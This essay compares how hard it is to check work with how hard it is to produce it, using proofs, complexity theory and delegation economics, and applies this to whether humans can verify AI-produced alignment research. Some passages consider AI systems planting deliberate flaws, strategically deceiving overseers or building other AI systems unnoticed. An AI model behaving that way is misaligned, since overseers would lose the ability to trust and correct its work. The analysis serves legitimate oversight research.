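# How long does it take to see that a solution is wrong? Measuring the difficulty of checking against the difficulty of producing

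## Producing a solution, checking it, and seeing what is wrong with it

Solving a problem and checking someone else's solution are separate tasks, and the effort they take can differ enormously. Sudoku is the usual example. The solver has to fill a nine-by-nine grid so that every row, column and three-by-three box holds each digit from 1 to 9 once, and a hard puzzle can take an evening. Checking a finished grid takes a few minutes and no special skill, because it only involves looking over 27 groups of nine cells and confirming that the digits printed in the puzzle are unchanged.

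An error in a long mathematical proof can be hard to find. Suppose that step 2,100 of a 3,000-step proof relies on the claim that n² + n + 41 is prime for every whole number n from 0 upwards. The claim is false, because n = 40 gives 1681, which is 41 × 41. But the first forty values, starting with 41, 43, 47 and 53, are all prime, so a careful reader could spend days on the proof, test the claim several times, and still accept it.

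Generation is producing a solution to a problem, and verification is deciding whether a proposed solution is good enough to accept. A solution can be good enough without being perfect, since almost any long piece of work contains harmless slips. A flaw is a defect that would make an informed judge reject the solution for its stated purpose. The claim about primes is a flaw if the theorem depends on it, but a misprint in the proof is not.

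How long a flaw takes to see depends on what the reader already knows. The time to find is the hours a reader needs to discover a flaw that nobody has pointed out. The time to confirm is the hours she needs to agree that a flaw is real once someone has pointed it out. If there may be no flaw, the relevant measure is the time to accept, which is the hours she must search without finding one before she can reasonably treat the solution as sound.

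Some illustrative numbers show how far these can drift apart. Let the reader spend two minutes on each step, so that one pass through the proof takes 100 hours, and let her have an even chance of noticing the false step each time she comes to it. On average she will fail once before she succeeds. With the flaw equally likely to sit anywhere, the successful pass takes about 50 hours more, which puts the time to find at roughly 150 hours. If a colleague tells her to try n = 40 in step 2,100, she does one multiplication, looks at whether the theorem really needs the step, and has her answer in perhaps ten minutes. Now suppose that she hears nothing from anyone, finds nothing, and began by thinking the proof as likely to be flawed as not. After k clean passes the probability that it contains such a flaw is

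$$\frac{1}{1+2^k}$$

which is one in three after the first pass and drops below 5% only after the fifth. Her time to accept is then 500 hours. Even that is optimistic, since the formula treats the passes as independent, and somebody whom the step satisfied once will probably let it through again.

The reader's training changes the numbers too. A number theorist may see without calculating that n = 41 makes all three terms multiples of 41, and so spot the flaw as soon as she reaches the line. The same split between finding and confirming appears in software. In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, the AI researcher Jan Leike imagines a language model that writes an entire code base. He argues that people would struggle to find subtle bugs in the code but would find it much easier to judge whether a bug pointed out by a second model was real.

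A reader who gives up after 40 hours leaves a censored observation, meaning we know only that her time to find is more than 40 hours. To measure how well readers detect errors, experimenters can insert a known error, called a planted flaw, into a solution. A deliberate flaw is one that the producer hid on purpose. It may well take longer to find than an honest mistake, because the producer could put it where readers were least likely to look.

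The verification gap is the difference between the effort of producing a solution and the effort of checking it. If the proof took 2,000 hours to write, the gap is 1,500 hours when checking means reading until one may accept it, which takes 500 hours, and nearly the full 2,000 when checking means confirming a reported error. People with the same facts can therefore disagree about the gap if they don't say which kind of checking they mean. The gap can also be zero or negative. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei notes that checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them, and that anyone can propose a new diet in a sentence, but establishing its benefits would take years. He adds that preparation can widen the gap. Checking a competition problem is trivial with an answer key, and checking a program is nearly so with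 good test cases, though somebody has to write the key or the tests first.

(Chip designers already use the phrase for something else. *i created the verification gap*, a paper from a conference on chip verification, gives as the most widely accepted definition the difference between verification productivity and design productivity. In that trade a widening gap is bad news, since it means that engineers can design more than they can check.)

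### P, NP and the witness

Much of the intuition that checking is easier comes from computational complexity theory, which sorts problems by how fast the work grows with the size of the input. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can answer in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps stays below some fixed power of the input's size, such as its square or cube. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a witness, a piece of evidence that lets a computer check the claim in polynomial time.

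For sudoku, the question is whether a given grid has a valid completion, and the witness is the completed grid. The theory concerns how the work grows with the size of the puzzle, so it needs puzzles of every size. On a grid with N rows, the checker reads each of the N² cells three times, once for its row, once for its column and once for its box, so the work grows only as the square of N. The solver faces far more possibilities. An ordinary puzzle with 30 printed digits leaves 51 blanks, and there are about 5 × 10⁴⁸ ways to fill them, although a sensible solver rules out nearly all of them without trying them. The consultant John Cook gives a more extreme example in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*. If someone multiplies two 1,000-digit primes and hands over only the product, recovering the primes is practically impossible, but checking a proposed pair takes a split second. The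 pair is the witness. In the flawed proof, the witness is the number 40, which lets anyone confirm in moments that the claim about primes fails.

Every problem in P is also in NP, because a checker who can solve the problem quickly can ignore the witness and solve it. Nobody has settled whether the two classes are the same. Most computer scientists believe that they differ, according to *Oversight*, a textbook chapter from CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety. If they do differ, there are problems whose answers are quick to check but which no method solves quickly.

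Checking a solution is not always easier than producing one. *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, a short essay on an internet forum, argues that NP contains only problems whose solutions are easy to verify, so the conjecture that P ≠ NP compares checking with solving only where checking is already easy. Elsewhere, checking can be harder. Writing a computer program that eventually stops is trivial, but no general method can tell whether an arbitrary program will stop.

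The objection is correct but incomplete, and it makes the conjecture sound emptier than it is. One reader of the essay replied that the definition of NP guarantees quick checking but not slow solving. That some problems have easily checked answers but no quick method of solution is a substantive claim about algorithms.

A proof that P and NP differ would be little help to an employer who wants to know whether she can check her accountant's work. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth (2024) traces much of his disagreement with Paul Christiano, another AI researcher, to how easy checking is. In the discussion below the essay, one participant gives the example of buying a fridge. He cannot write down a formal test that a fridge passes exactly when it is the best one for him by his own long-term values. Another participant replied that this is a different kind of difficulty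 from the one complexity theory studies. A hard computational problem has a precise statement and often a hopelessly slow method of solution, whereas nobody has stated the fridge problem precisely enough for a computer to start on it. Most of the work that people delegate lies somewhere between solving a sudoku and choosing a fridge, and the theorems can't be used to work out where.

### One counterexample against every place a flaw could be

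The definition of NP requires a witness when the answer is "yes" but not when it is "no", and everyday checking has a similar asymmetry. Someone who has completed a sudoku can show the grid, but someone who believes that a sudoku has no completion has nothing so simple to show.

Claims about flaws have the same form. Let F(x) mean "there is a flaw at place x". A solution is flawed if F(x) holds for some x, which one example can show, but it is sound only if F(x) fails for every x, which no single example can show. In the proof, n = 40 refutes the claim about primes, while the forty successes from 0 to 39 do not prove it. CeSIA makes the same point about software security, where an attacker needs only one hole but the person checking has to rule out holes everywhere. Cook asks how someone whose search finds nothing can know that she has looked hard enough. The time to accept is an attempt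 to answer that question in hours, and the answer always depends on an estimate of how often a search of that kind would have missed a flaw that was there.

Sudoku avoids this difficulty because the list of places where a flaw could be is short and complete. If all 27 rows, columns and boxes are valid and the printed digits are unchanged, the solution is correct. The proof also has a complete list, its 3,000 steps, but a single step can be a claim about infinitely many numbers. Nobody has a complete list of the places where a business plan or a large program could be wrong.

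Sometimes a short argument can rule out every possibility at once, which proves that something does not exist. Suppose that someone wants two numbers x and y with x at least 3, y at least 3, and x + y at most 5. There are infinitely many pairs to try, but adding the first two conditions shows that x + y is at least 6, which contradicts the third and rules out all of them. Cook mentions certificates of this sort for problems that have no solution, and others which show that a large number is prime, that is, that no smaller number except 1 divides it. If a producer can supply such a certificate, the person checking can accept the answer within minutes. Much of what people delegate does not come with one, and perhaps could not.

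Fixing flaws as they are found is a weaker substitute. A participant in the discussion of *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* described a loop in which an AI system points out a problem, people repair it, and the system checks again. Each report may be easy to confirm, but the participant doubted that the loop helps, because people want a reason to believe that the finished work does exactly what they asked for, and confirmed repairs don't give them one. This seems too pessimistic if the system is known to catch most flaws of the relevant kind. In that case, finding no more flaws is some evidence that the work is right, as a clean pass was for the reader of the proof. It is very weak evidence if nobody knows how much the system misses.

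### Sorting flaws by the hours they take

The proposal to measure how hard flaws are to notice comes from the same discussion. One participant had argued that the scarcity of known examples proves little, because people would mostly miss flaws that are hard to see. Another replied that one can look for examples in which a problem takes one, ten or a hundred hours to notice, and for examples that only someone with a lot of expertise can evaluate. A test based on this suggestion would gather problems and flawed solutions to them from many fields, sort them by whether the flaw takes one, ten or a hundred hours to recognise, and count how often recognising it requires expert knowledge.

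The original remark doesn't specify whether it means the time to find a flaw or the time to confirm one. "Notice" suggests the time to find, but the same participant then cites programs with hidden malicious behaviour that laypeople recognise quickly once somebody has pointed it out, which is the time to confirm. In the invented proof, the flaw takes well under an hour to confirm and more than a hundred hours to find. A collection of flaws that are quick to confirm would support the view that people can judge criticism of work they could not have criticised themselves, but it would not show how many flaws go unreported. In the discussion below Wentworth's essay, one participant said that the disagreement over ease of checking is very testable, but that testing it would take a lot of work because it requires deep investigations of many unrelated things.

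The cost might be worth paying, because delegation depends on the answer. Cook (2025), in *Automation and Validation*, remarks that an AI system whose work is correct 90% of the time could be very valuable, provided that its users can tell which 10% is wrong. A little algebra shows how much checking that condition allows. Let a task take g hours to do oneself and c hours to check, let a share q of the delegated work be sound, and suppose that the delegator catches every flawed piece and redoes it. Leaving aside what the producer charges, each task costs her c + (1 − q)g hours on average, and she saves time whenever

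$$c < qg$$

With a ten-hour task and q at 90%, she can spend up to nine hours checking before it would be faster to do the task herself. If the flaws show within an hour, she spends an average of two hours per task instead of ten. If they take a hundred hours to find, she can't catch most of them in nine hours, so she must either accept that about one piece in ten is bad, without knowing which, or do the work herself, with whatever mistakes she would make.

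If only an expert can recognise the flaw, extra time may not help a non-expert at all. Someone who hires an accountant because she knows no accounting needs a second accountant to check the first one's work, and she also needs some way to judge the second.

How much this matters depends on how much harm an unseen flaw does. Wentworth thinks most goods in his house are worse than they need to be in ways that buyers don't notice, which is an annoyance. He expects the same failure when people delegate AI safety research to AI systems, where he thinks the unnoticed defects could be the important ones. CeSIA sets out the hopeful case, in which checking is easier than producing a solution, so people might be able to delegate that research to AI models and verify the results.

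## The case that checking is usually much easier

In 2022 Paul Christiano disputed a claim by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, that people couldn't verify important work proposed by AI systems. This included alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend. Christiano thought Yudkowsky was probably wrong and clearly overconfident. He wrote that the claim didn't fit practical experience in research and development, where verification is "much, much easier than generation in virtually every domain".

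A reader asked for five or ten examples from unrelated fields. Christiano named five and warned that he had worked in only a few of them.

In theoretical computer science, the field he knows best, he thinks recognising a good paper is easier than writing one. He thinks this is true even on topics that nobody has yet put into formal mathematics, because a mediocre researcher can still recognise an important new concept that she couldn't have come up with. He thinks it also holds in machine learning, provided the reader inspects the code or waits for an independent replication, because a paper usually contains too little data to settle whether the result is right.

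For software, the person checking must be able to use the program, get clear explanations of what the programmer did and why, and have the programmer write good tests. In physics, Christiano says it is much easier to verify that general relativity explains known phenomena than to invent the theory, and easier to verify how the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, supports a claim than to design and build the collider. These comparisons hold only if the observations already exist and somebody has already paid for the collider, conditions Christiano leaves unstated.

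His fourth example is computer hardware. Verifying that someone has built a good graphics chip or quantum computer is much easier than building one, and he calls this completely clear if the buyer can run experiments on the hardware. He thinks a design and a manufacturing process are almost certainly easier to check than to produce too, but he has less first-hand experience of that. His last group covers philosophy, forecasting about the far future and ideas for alignment. He admits that there is less objective evidence for these and that other people have different intuitions. It still seems obvious to him that checking is much easier, particularly if the author has to supply a convincing justification.

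How long checking takes depends on whether someone has already done the work these conditions describe. Suppose a machine learning result took 600 hours to produce, the paper takes 3 hours to read, and repeating the experiment takes 100 hours. If another group has already repeated it, a reader can judge the result in 3 hours, or 1/200 of the time it took to produce. If she has to repeat it herself, she needs 103 hours, or about a sixth of that time.

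Without the conditions, checking may no longer be easier. Wei says that for some data-processing programs, following and verifying another person's code takes as long as writing one's own. Jan Leike, who shares Christiano's general view, treats it as an open question how much easier evaluation is without feedback from the real world. For example, he asks whether judging code is still easier than writing it if the judge isn't allowed to run it.

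Christiano also seems to assume in his list that the producer cooperates, and another reader asked whether the claim holds when the producer is trying to deceive. Christiano replied that someone who tries her hardest to make hardware that people will think is useful will typically end up making useful hardware. He thought that making hardware that only seems useful was possible but apparently much harder. In a separate exchange, he said that fooling the judge is obviously easier than doing good work when the evaluation is short. He expects good work to become the easier option quite quickly as the evaluation gets longer and well-informed critics look for flaws, though how quickly depends on the kind of work. This is convincing for a chip, which anyone can test by running a demanding program, but less so for a product whose faults take ten years to appear, because no evaluation of reasonable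 length would reveal them.

### What people gain from work they cannot do

Christiano thinks most people's intuitions about checking come from everyday experience, not from complexity theory. Reviewing a paper is easier than writing it. Investigators often catch fraud with a tiny fraction of the effort that went into committing it. Christiano can tell that a program is useful to him more easily than he could write it. He gives these cases more weight than programs that nobody can analyse, because someone who delegates can send back work she can't judge. In the discussion of *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, another participant says he can tell that his water bottle is watertight and that his pepper grinder grinds pepper, though he couldn't make either.

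Behind such examples is an argument with two premises and a conclusion:

1. People gain from work that they could not do themselves.
2. They could not gain from it if they were unable to tell good work from bad.
3. So telling good work from bad is usually cheaper than doing the work.

People gain from work they couldn't do themselves, but it is less clear how far one can generalise from this. Wentworth objects that people select problems whose solutions are easy to verify, because those are the easiest to outsource and so the most likely to be profitable. If he is right, we can learn little from the success of delegation about work that people don't delegate, or never attempt, because they couldn't judge the result.

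The conclusion is also weaker than it looks, because it leaves open whose effort counts. Suppose a homeowner would need 3,000 hours to learn to rewire her house, and an electrician can do the job in 30. If she could judge his work only after 1,500 hours of study, checking would take her half as long as learning to do the job, but fifty times as long as the job takes him, so she would never check it. For the argument to matter in practice, checking has to be a small burden compared with the expert's fee, not only compared with becoming an expert.

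The remaining claim is that people could not gain from delegating if they were unable to tell good work from bad. Wentworth reasons from easy checking to successful delegation when he takes Christiano's view to imply that delegation is "fundamentally viable in some deep, general sense". The argument above goes from successful delegation to easy checking, so it fails if something else could make delegation succeed.

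Taken literally, the claim is false. Suppose that a buyer pays a price p for work that is worth v to her if it is sound and does her further harm h if it is flawed, and that she can never tell which she has received. If a share q of such work is sound, she gains on average whenever

$$qv-(1-q)h>p, \quad\text{that is, whenever}\quad q>\frac{p+h}{v+h}$$

If a buyer pays 60 for each piece of work, gains 100 in value when it is sound and suffers 50 in harm when it is not, she breaks even without checking any of it as long as just over 73% is sound. If 90% is sound, she gains an average of 25 per purchase.

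Something must keep the share of sound work that high, though, and the usual candidates are reputation, warranties and trust. Reputation depends on customers who notice flaws and tell others. No single customer needs to be good at it. If every unit of some product has the same flaw and each of 200 buyers has a 2% chance of noticing it, the chance that at least one of them does is

$$1-0.98^{200}\approx 98\%$$

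A warranty helps only if the buyer notices a fault and traces it to the product before the warranty expires. Wentworth describes getting a sore neck at his desk and having to investigate before he realised that the chair, desk and screen held his head at an awkward angle. Few people would return a chair for that reason. Trusting a doctor's licence means trusting that the examiners could tell competent candidates from incompetent ones. Trusting someone's honesty gives some protection against deliberate flaws, but none against mistakes.

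So the buyer doesn't need to be able to tell good work from bad, but somebody usually must eventually do so, often enough for producers to care. This requirement gives the argument some force. For most of what people buy, somebody does find a good share of the serious flaws at a bearable cost. But that person may find them years after the sale, and the cost may be bearable only because thousands of customers share it. Someone who must accept or reject a single new piece of work next week can't wait years or split the cost with thousands of others. She can rely on the producer's record with other problems, as one participant in a discussion of alignment research suggested, but that record is informative only if the new work resembles the old.

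### Athletes, smartphones and research papers

Leike (2022), in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, gives the same idea as one of five reasons for optimism. He calls "evaluation is easier than generation" a very general principle that holds across many domains, including alignment research. In a February 2023 talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, he supports it with examples from sport and shopping. Seeing who is playing well is much easier than playing well; otherwise, nobody would know which athletes were good enough to be professionals. Working out which smartphone you prefer is also much easier than building one.

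Both examples are true, but they are favourable to the claim that checking is easier. A sport's rules determine who has won, and Leike himself remarks that one can see the result of a chess game without understanding the strategy. A phone's owner can judge the screen and battery within a week, but probably not its security. When the discussion turned to economic policy, Leike wondered whether anyone has a good system for telling which policies are good.

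He also acknowledges exceptions from cryptography. It is easier to encrypt a message than to break the encryption, and easier to sign your name than to establish whether a scribble is your signature. An audience member pointed out that digital signatures work the other way round, since they are very hard to produce without the secret key but anyone can verify them. The two kinds of signature serve much the same purpose, but cryptographers designed the digital kind to be easy to check.

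Leike also argues that judging research is easier than producing it. If judging an alignment idea were as hard as having it, anyone with a good idea would struggle to communicate it, because nobody else could evaluate it with less effort than it would take to think of it independently. Everyone would have to wait until everyone else had the same idea, which he finds "kind of rough and also weird".

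Ideas spread, so accepting them evidently takes less effort than having them, but bad ideas spread too. When Leike made a similar argument in a forum discussion, one participant replied that the more likely problem was that people are too easily convinced by informal arguments with hidden flaws. I expect readers to do better than chance at judging ideas. The fact that members of a field learn from one another's papers is some evidence that they do, but not that they reject nearly everything that is wrong.

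In the same discussion, Leike distinguished his principle from the much stronger claim that people could tell all good alignment proposals from bad ones, or at least would never accept a bad one. He thought the stronger claim was unlikely to be true, and hoped instead that people could check proposals with the help of AI systems. More recently, in Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, he says that researchers are still doing alignment "on easy mode" because their models aren't really superhuman yet.

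In 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that a paper takes him months or years of hard work, but that he needs only a couple of hours to tell whether someone else's is any good, though perhaps longer to catch fraud. If we read "months" as four months of 160 hours each, writing takes 320 times as long as judging. This is one researcher's impression of his own reading, and he reports no test of it. Two hours may well be enough to reject a paper with a glaring flaw, but accepting one may take longer because some flaws, such as fraud, are harder to find. Aschenbrenner also expects that checking will eventually stop being easier. He doubts that GPT-3, an early language model, could reliably catch misbehavior by its more capable successor, GPT-4.

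Wei asks what makes a task easy to verify in the first place, and lists five conditions:

- Everyone agrees on which solutions are good.
- Verifying a solution takes a few seconds.
- One can verify many solutions at the same time.
- The outcome of the check follows the real quality of the solution closely.
- One can rank the solutions to a problem by how good they are, instead of only passing or failing them.

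He chose these conditions because they make it easy to train AI systems on a task, and he predicts that AI will solve every task that is solvable and easy to verify. One of his examples is finding the smallest hexagon that will hold eleven hexagons of side one. A computer can confirm almost instantly that the eleven fit without overlapping, and it can rank solutions by the side length of the outer hexagon.

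The conditions cast doubt on another of his examples. He says that building a website like Instagram takes a team of engineers many years, but that any layperson can quickly verify that it is working properly. A layperson can verify that the pages load and the photographs appear, but a site can pass that check while exposing everyone's password, so the result of the check does not closely track the site's quality.

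Christiano's fields vary widely in how well they meet this standard. Running test programs on a chip nearly meets all five conditions. A paper in theoretical computer science takes far longer than a few seconds to judge, and philosophers don't agree on which solutions are good. Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, draws a similar distinction within alignment research. He is especially optimistic about automating the research that people can evaluate through experiments and formal methods, and he hopes to use a lot of it to help with the conceptual work, which is harder to judge. I find this more defensible than a principle that covers all research equally, because it ties the ease of checking to something we can look for in advance.

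### A tenfold advantage and a reviewer with five hours

Christiano and Leike say that checking is easier than producing, while Wei's limit of a few seconds is about whether checking is easy in absolute terms. *Five neglected work areas that could reduce AI risk*, by Scher and a co-author (2023), stresses this difference. Even if evaluation is easier than generation, it may not be easy in absolute terms, or relative to the resources people have for it. It may also depend on different resources.

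Suppose a report took 1,000 hours to produce and takes 100 hours to check, but its reviewer has only five hours. If the report has one flaw, equally likely to be anywhere in it, and she is certain to notice it when she gets there, she has a 5% chance of finding it. If she began by thinking the report was as likely to be flawed as not, then after five hours without finding anything she should still put the probability of a flaw at about 49%. Checking is ten times faster than producing, but that doesn't help her, because she learns almost nothing in the time she has.

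In general, let g be the hours of production, c the hours of checking and b the hours that the reviewer has. She can finish only if c is at most b, which means that

$$\frac{g}{c}\ge\frac{g}{b}$$

For this report, checking would have to be at least 200 times faster than producing. Aschenbrenner's couple of hours would meet that requirement, if two hours really were enough. If checking is always ten times faster, the largest piece of work she can check completely is one that took 50 hours to produce. A reader of Christiano's list worried about this, asking whether the analogies would still hold once plans became complex enough. They might not, even if checking stayed faster by the same factor.

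Twenty reviewers with five hours each could cover the whole report and find the flaw, provided it lies within one person's share. If chapter 2 contradicts chapter 19 and different people read them, all twenty may approve their parts. The difference in resources matters most when machines produce the work. Suppose an AI system writes 200 reports a day, each of which would have taken an expert ten hours to write, and an expert can check one in an hour. Ten experts working eight hours a day can check 80, leaving 120 unread. More computers would increase the number of reports but wouldn't help with the unread ones unless the computers could also do some of the checking.

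In the discussion of Wentworth's essay, one participant offered a reasonable defense of Christiano's position. He said that he doesn't much care whether his refrigerator has flaws he failed to notice, unless making a better one from scratch would be easier than noticing them. Comparing the difficulty of checking with the difficulty of producing makes sense when the alternative to delegating a job is to do it oneself, and a refrigerator with an unnoticed defect is still much better than anything most people could build. But sometimes the alternative is to leave the job undone. An engineer with five hours to approve a new bridge can refuse to open it, and if a hidden flaw could bring the bridge down, she needs to know whether five hours are enough to find it.

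## The case that checking is often as hard as producing

Wentworth's clearest example of checking being harder than producing is a program that halts, meaning it eventually stops running. Anyone who has programmed can write one in a single line that prints "hello". But in 1936 Alan Turing proved that no method can correctly decide, for every program, whether it halts.

Suppose someone had written a perfect checker, which could always predict whether a program will halt. A programmer could then write a program that runs the checker on its own code and does the opposite of what the checker predicts, looping forever if the prediction is that it will halt and halting if the prediction is that it will run forever. The checker is wrong either way, so it wasn't perfect. Running the program and waiting doesn't solve the problem either, because a program that is still running after a year might stop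 the next day.

Several readers of Wentworth's essay thought the comparison was lopsided, because the producer picks one program while the checker has to handle all of them. Christiano compared it to asking for a pile of sand more than six inches tall. He could meet that requirement himself by making a twelve-inch pile, but checking a pile that is 6.0000001 inches tall would take a very precise instrument and an exact definition of "tall". In practice he would ask for a taller pile. Likewise, if he asked for a program that halts and received one that searches for a contradiction in arithmetic, he would ask for a different program.

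The buyer can also ask for a proof that the program halts. The programmer presumably had some reason to think it does, and can supply that reason with the code. If the program has no loops and never calls itself, the buyer can see at a glance that it halts. If the proof is too hard to follow, the buyer can reject both the proof and the program.

These replies show that the halting problem has little bearing on ordinary delegation, but they depend on the buyer realising when something is unclear. Wentworth answered that the difficulty comes from having to cover every possible input, and that an adversary would look for an input that fools both the buyer and her test. A participant in the discussion of *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* argues similarly that a code reviewer who is confused can ask for an explanation, but one who misreads the code and thinks she understands it has no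 reason to ask. He expects good reviewers to misread code only rarely, though he admits that some bugs still get past review.

### Two primes and a slow proof

Another reader offered a cleaner example. Someone asked for a number that is the product of exactly two primes can pick two primes and multiply them. Checking the answer is much harder for someone who sees only the product. If the number is 1,022,117, which is 1,009 × 1,013, a person checking by trial division would have to try 168 primes that don't divide it before reaching 1,009. With primes as long as Cook's, nobody knows a practical way to recognise such a product.

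The example with two primes avoids the main complaint about the halting problem, because it concerns a single number and a checker can always settle the question given enough time. Checking is hard because the producer has information that the checker lacks. The difficulty disappears once the producer reveals the two primes, so the example supports Christiano's advice to ask for a justification.

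Checking a justification can take longer than producing it. In computer science, a graph is a set of points with lines joining some of them, and two graphs are isomorphic if renaming the points of one turns it into the other. If two graphs are isomorphic, the renaming proves it. If they aren't, no renaming works, and for graphs with 20 points there are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ to rule out.

Banković, Drecun and Marić (2023), in *A Proof System for Graph (Non)-Isomorphism Verification*, describe a program that puts a graph into a standard form, which two graphs share exactly when they are isomorphic. The program also writes a proof that the form is right, and a second program checks the proof. Across 709 graphs, finding the form and writing the proof took on average 56% as long as checking when the program wrote the proof after its search, and 22% when it wrote the proof during the search. In the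 most extreme cases, checking took hundreds of times as long as finding the form and writing the proof, though on some graphs it was up to three and a half times faster.

Even with a complete proof supplied, the computer usually spent longer checking the proof than producing it. Banković and colleagues made the checker slow on purpose. It has about 1,600 lines of mostly simple code that tries possibilities by brute force, so that people can trust it, while the program that finds the answer uses many tricks to save time. For a person deciding whether to believe the answer, though, checking is probably less work than producing, because she can inspect the simple program instead of the complicated one. The checker also exposed bugs in the other program during development.

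### Code, connectors and ciphers

In Wentworth's everyday examples, the solutions don't come with proofs. In one, he hires a contractor to write part of an app and receives a big chunk of C code. He wants to know whether it does what he asked and whether it has security holes. Software can prove that code meets a formal specification, but he says that writing the specification takes at least as much work as writing the code. Even with such a proof, he would expect a security expert to distrust its assumptions.

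Another participant suggested that reviewing can be harder because an author can stick to methods she understands well, while a reviewer has to deal with whatever the author chose to do. This probably matters most for small pieces of work. One programmer in the discussion said that if a colleague wrote the next step of his code, he would be lost and would rather have done it himself. He can usually review a whole feature much faster than he could build it, but he often can't tell whether it was the right feature to build, because that depends on the plan for the whole project.

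Sometimes even the final result doesn't reveal who did good work. Wentworth imagines a company where 100 workers each make one part of an expensive product, which works only if every part is right. He makes the backup yellow connector, and the product fails. Suppose that each worker independently has a 1% chance of getting their part wrong. The product then works with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If it fails, the probability that his connector is faulty is

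$$\frac{0.01}{1-0.99^{100}}\approx 1.6\%$$

The product's total failure has raised the probability that he is at fault only from 1% to 1.6%. Finding out more would mean isolating the faulty parts, which Wentworth says would be a large and expensive project. If the product had worked, everyone would have known at once that the connector was fine.

Learning how to check also takes time. In a forum discussion about having AI systems do alignment research, Christiano said there was basically no question that recognising a good encryption method is easier than generating one. One participant answered with the example of AES, a widely used encryption method. He guessed that designing AES, given what cryptographers already knew, took perhaps 10% as much time as learning to recognise a good encryption method, which included discovering the relevant attacks. He added that nobody can yet prove that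 AES is secure. Part of the disagreement is about which work counts as checking. The designers of AES also needed to know about the attacks, so it seems unfair to attribute all of that research to checking.

The comparison also depends on how many mistakes the checker may miss. Wentworth says that reviewing papers is easier than writing them only because reviewers don't have to catch every problem. He expects that almost nobody would feel competent to review if missing a problem carried a death sentence. Christiano replied that nobody would be competent to write papers either if including an error carried the same penalty. For delegation, he thinks a meaningful chance of catching fraud is enough.

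Christiano is right that we should hold both sides to the same standard. Whether a meaningful chance of catching a cheat is enough depends on the penalty. If a cheat gains $10,000 when she gets away with it and loses $90,000 when she doesn't, she loses money on average once the chance of getting caught is above 10%. The penalty only deters someone who fears it, and it doesn't catch the honest mistakes she makes despite trying her best.

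### The work that people don't delegate

If Wentworth is right that people mostly delegate work they can judge, Christiano's everyday examples are a biased sample, and the bias could be large. Let s be the share of all kinds of work that is easy to judge, and suppose that people delegate a fraction a of the easy kinds and a fraction b of the hard kinds. Among the kinds of work that people delegate, the share that is easy to judge is

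$$\frac{sa}{sa+(1-s)b}$$

If only 20% of work is easy to check, and people delegate 90% of that work but 10% of the rest, then 69% of what they delegate is easy to check. Someone who looked only at delegated work would wrongly conclude that most work is easy to check.

The size of the bias depends on how often people delegate work that they can't judge, which they do fairly often. Most patients can't tell whether their surgeon did a good job, and most companies hire people without knowing how good they will be. One participant in the discussion of Wentworth's essay said that Christiano himself considers it hard to verify whether someone is good at their job. The bias matters a lot to someone who wants to delegate a kind of work that nobody has successfully delegated before, but less to someone who wants to delegate more of the work that people already delegate.

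People also redesign work to avoid difficult checks. A reader of the halting example noted that most websites don't let visitors post raw HTML, the code that web pages are written in, because it is hard to verify that it is harmless. They offer a simpler format instead. This supports Wentworth, since people no longer see the difficult check. But it is also hopeful, because the websites still get what they want without doing that check.

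Within a single product, Wentworth says, it is usually easy to outsource the properties that buyers can verify, but these rarely include everything the buyer cares about. One critic accused him of defending the modest claim that some properties are hard to check while relying on the much bolder claim that most important ones are. He replied that one hard-to-check property is enough to make AI dangerous if people's survival depends on it. His candidates include whether a system is strategically deceiving people and whether it is building another AI system. The critic answered that people can detect some forms of deception, and that detecting those would show how prone a training method is to producing deceptive systems. This is useful if the forms people can detect tend to occur along with the ones they can't.

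### Counting the proposals that look good

The discussion of AI systems doing alignment research also produced a counting argument that people will accept bad work. Among all possible ten-page documents, some would look like good alignment proposals to a human reader, and some of those would actually be good. The argument is that being good is an extra, complicated condition that reduces the number of documents exponentially, so nearly all the documents that look good are bad.

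One participant illustrated this with strings of 10,000 bits, of which there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. Perhaps 2¹⁰⁰⁰ of them are coherent English, 2²⁰⁰ look like promising alignment proposals to a human reviewer, and 2¹⁰⁰ are correct. A system that picks at random from the proposals that look promising would get a correct one with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰.

Christiano asked whether all the promising proposals would survive a serious review, such as a week of study by a top researcher, or would only look good in the short evaluations that developers use to train an AI system. The participant roughly estimated how many would still look good to Christiano as he examined them more closely. The last column below assumes that the 2¹⁰⁰ correct proposals pass every review.

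| Scrutiny | Proposals that still look good | Chance that a random one is correct |
|---|---|---|
| Training loop | 2³⁰⁰ | 2⁻²⁰⁰ |
| One day | 2²⁵⁰ | 2⁻¹⁵⁰ |
| One month | 2²⁰⁰ | 2⁻¹⁰⁰ |
| Five years | 2¹⁵⁰ | 2⁻⁵⁰ |

Even after five years, only about one in 10¹⁵ of the proposals that still look good is correct. Going from a day to a month multiplies the time by about 30, and going from a month to five years multiplies it by 60. Each increase cuts the number of bad proposals that still look good by the same factor of 2⁵⁰. If the pattern continued, the reader would need between 150 and 300 years to rule out the remaining bad proposals. The participant made these numbers up to illustrate the argument, so they aren't evidence about how quickly careful reading exposes bad proposals.

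Christiano replied that the argument applies just as well to human authors. It would imply that when a person tries to write something that looks like good alignment work, almost everything she writes will be persuasive but wrong, which he considered partly true. He also objected that the argument's conclusion is the same however good the reader is, until she is nearly perfect. He thought it would be more informative to imagine how delegating the work to sociopathic humans would go.

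The weak point is the assumption that the producer picks at random. Let B be the number of proposals that look good and C the number of those that are correct, and suppose that the producer is w times as likely to pick any given correct proposal as any given misleading one. The probability that the reader receives a correct proposal is then

$$\frac{wC}{wC+(B-C)}$$

With B = 2²⁰⁰ and C = 2¹⁰⁰, the chance reaches one half when w is about 2¹⁰⁰. If five years of scrutiny reduce B to 2¹⁵⁰, w only has to be about 2⁵⁰. Both values of w are enormous, but a producer who works out what is true before writing anything down could plausibly reach them, because she never considers most of the misleading proposals. Careful checking and a producer who aims at the truth can therefore partly replace each other, though we can't tell from the count alone how much of either we have.

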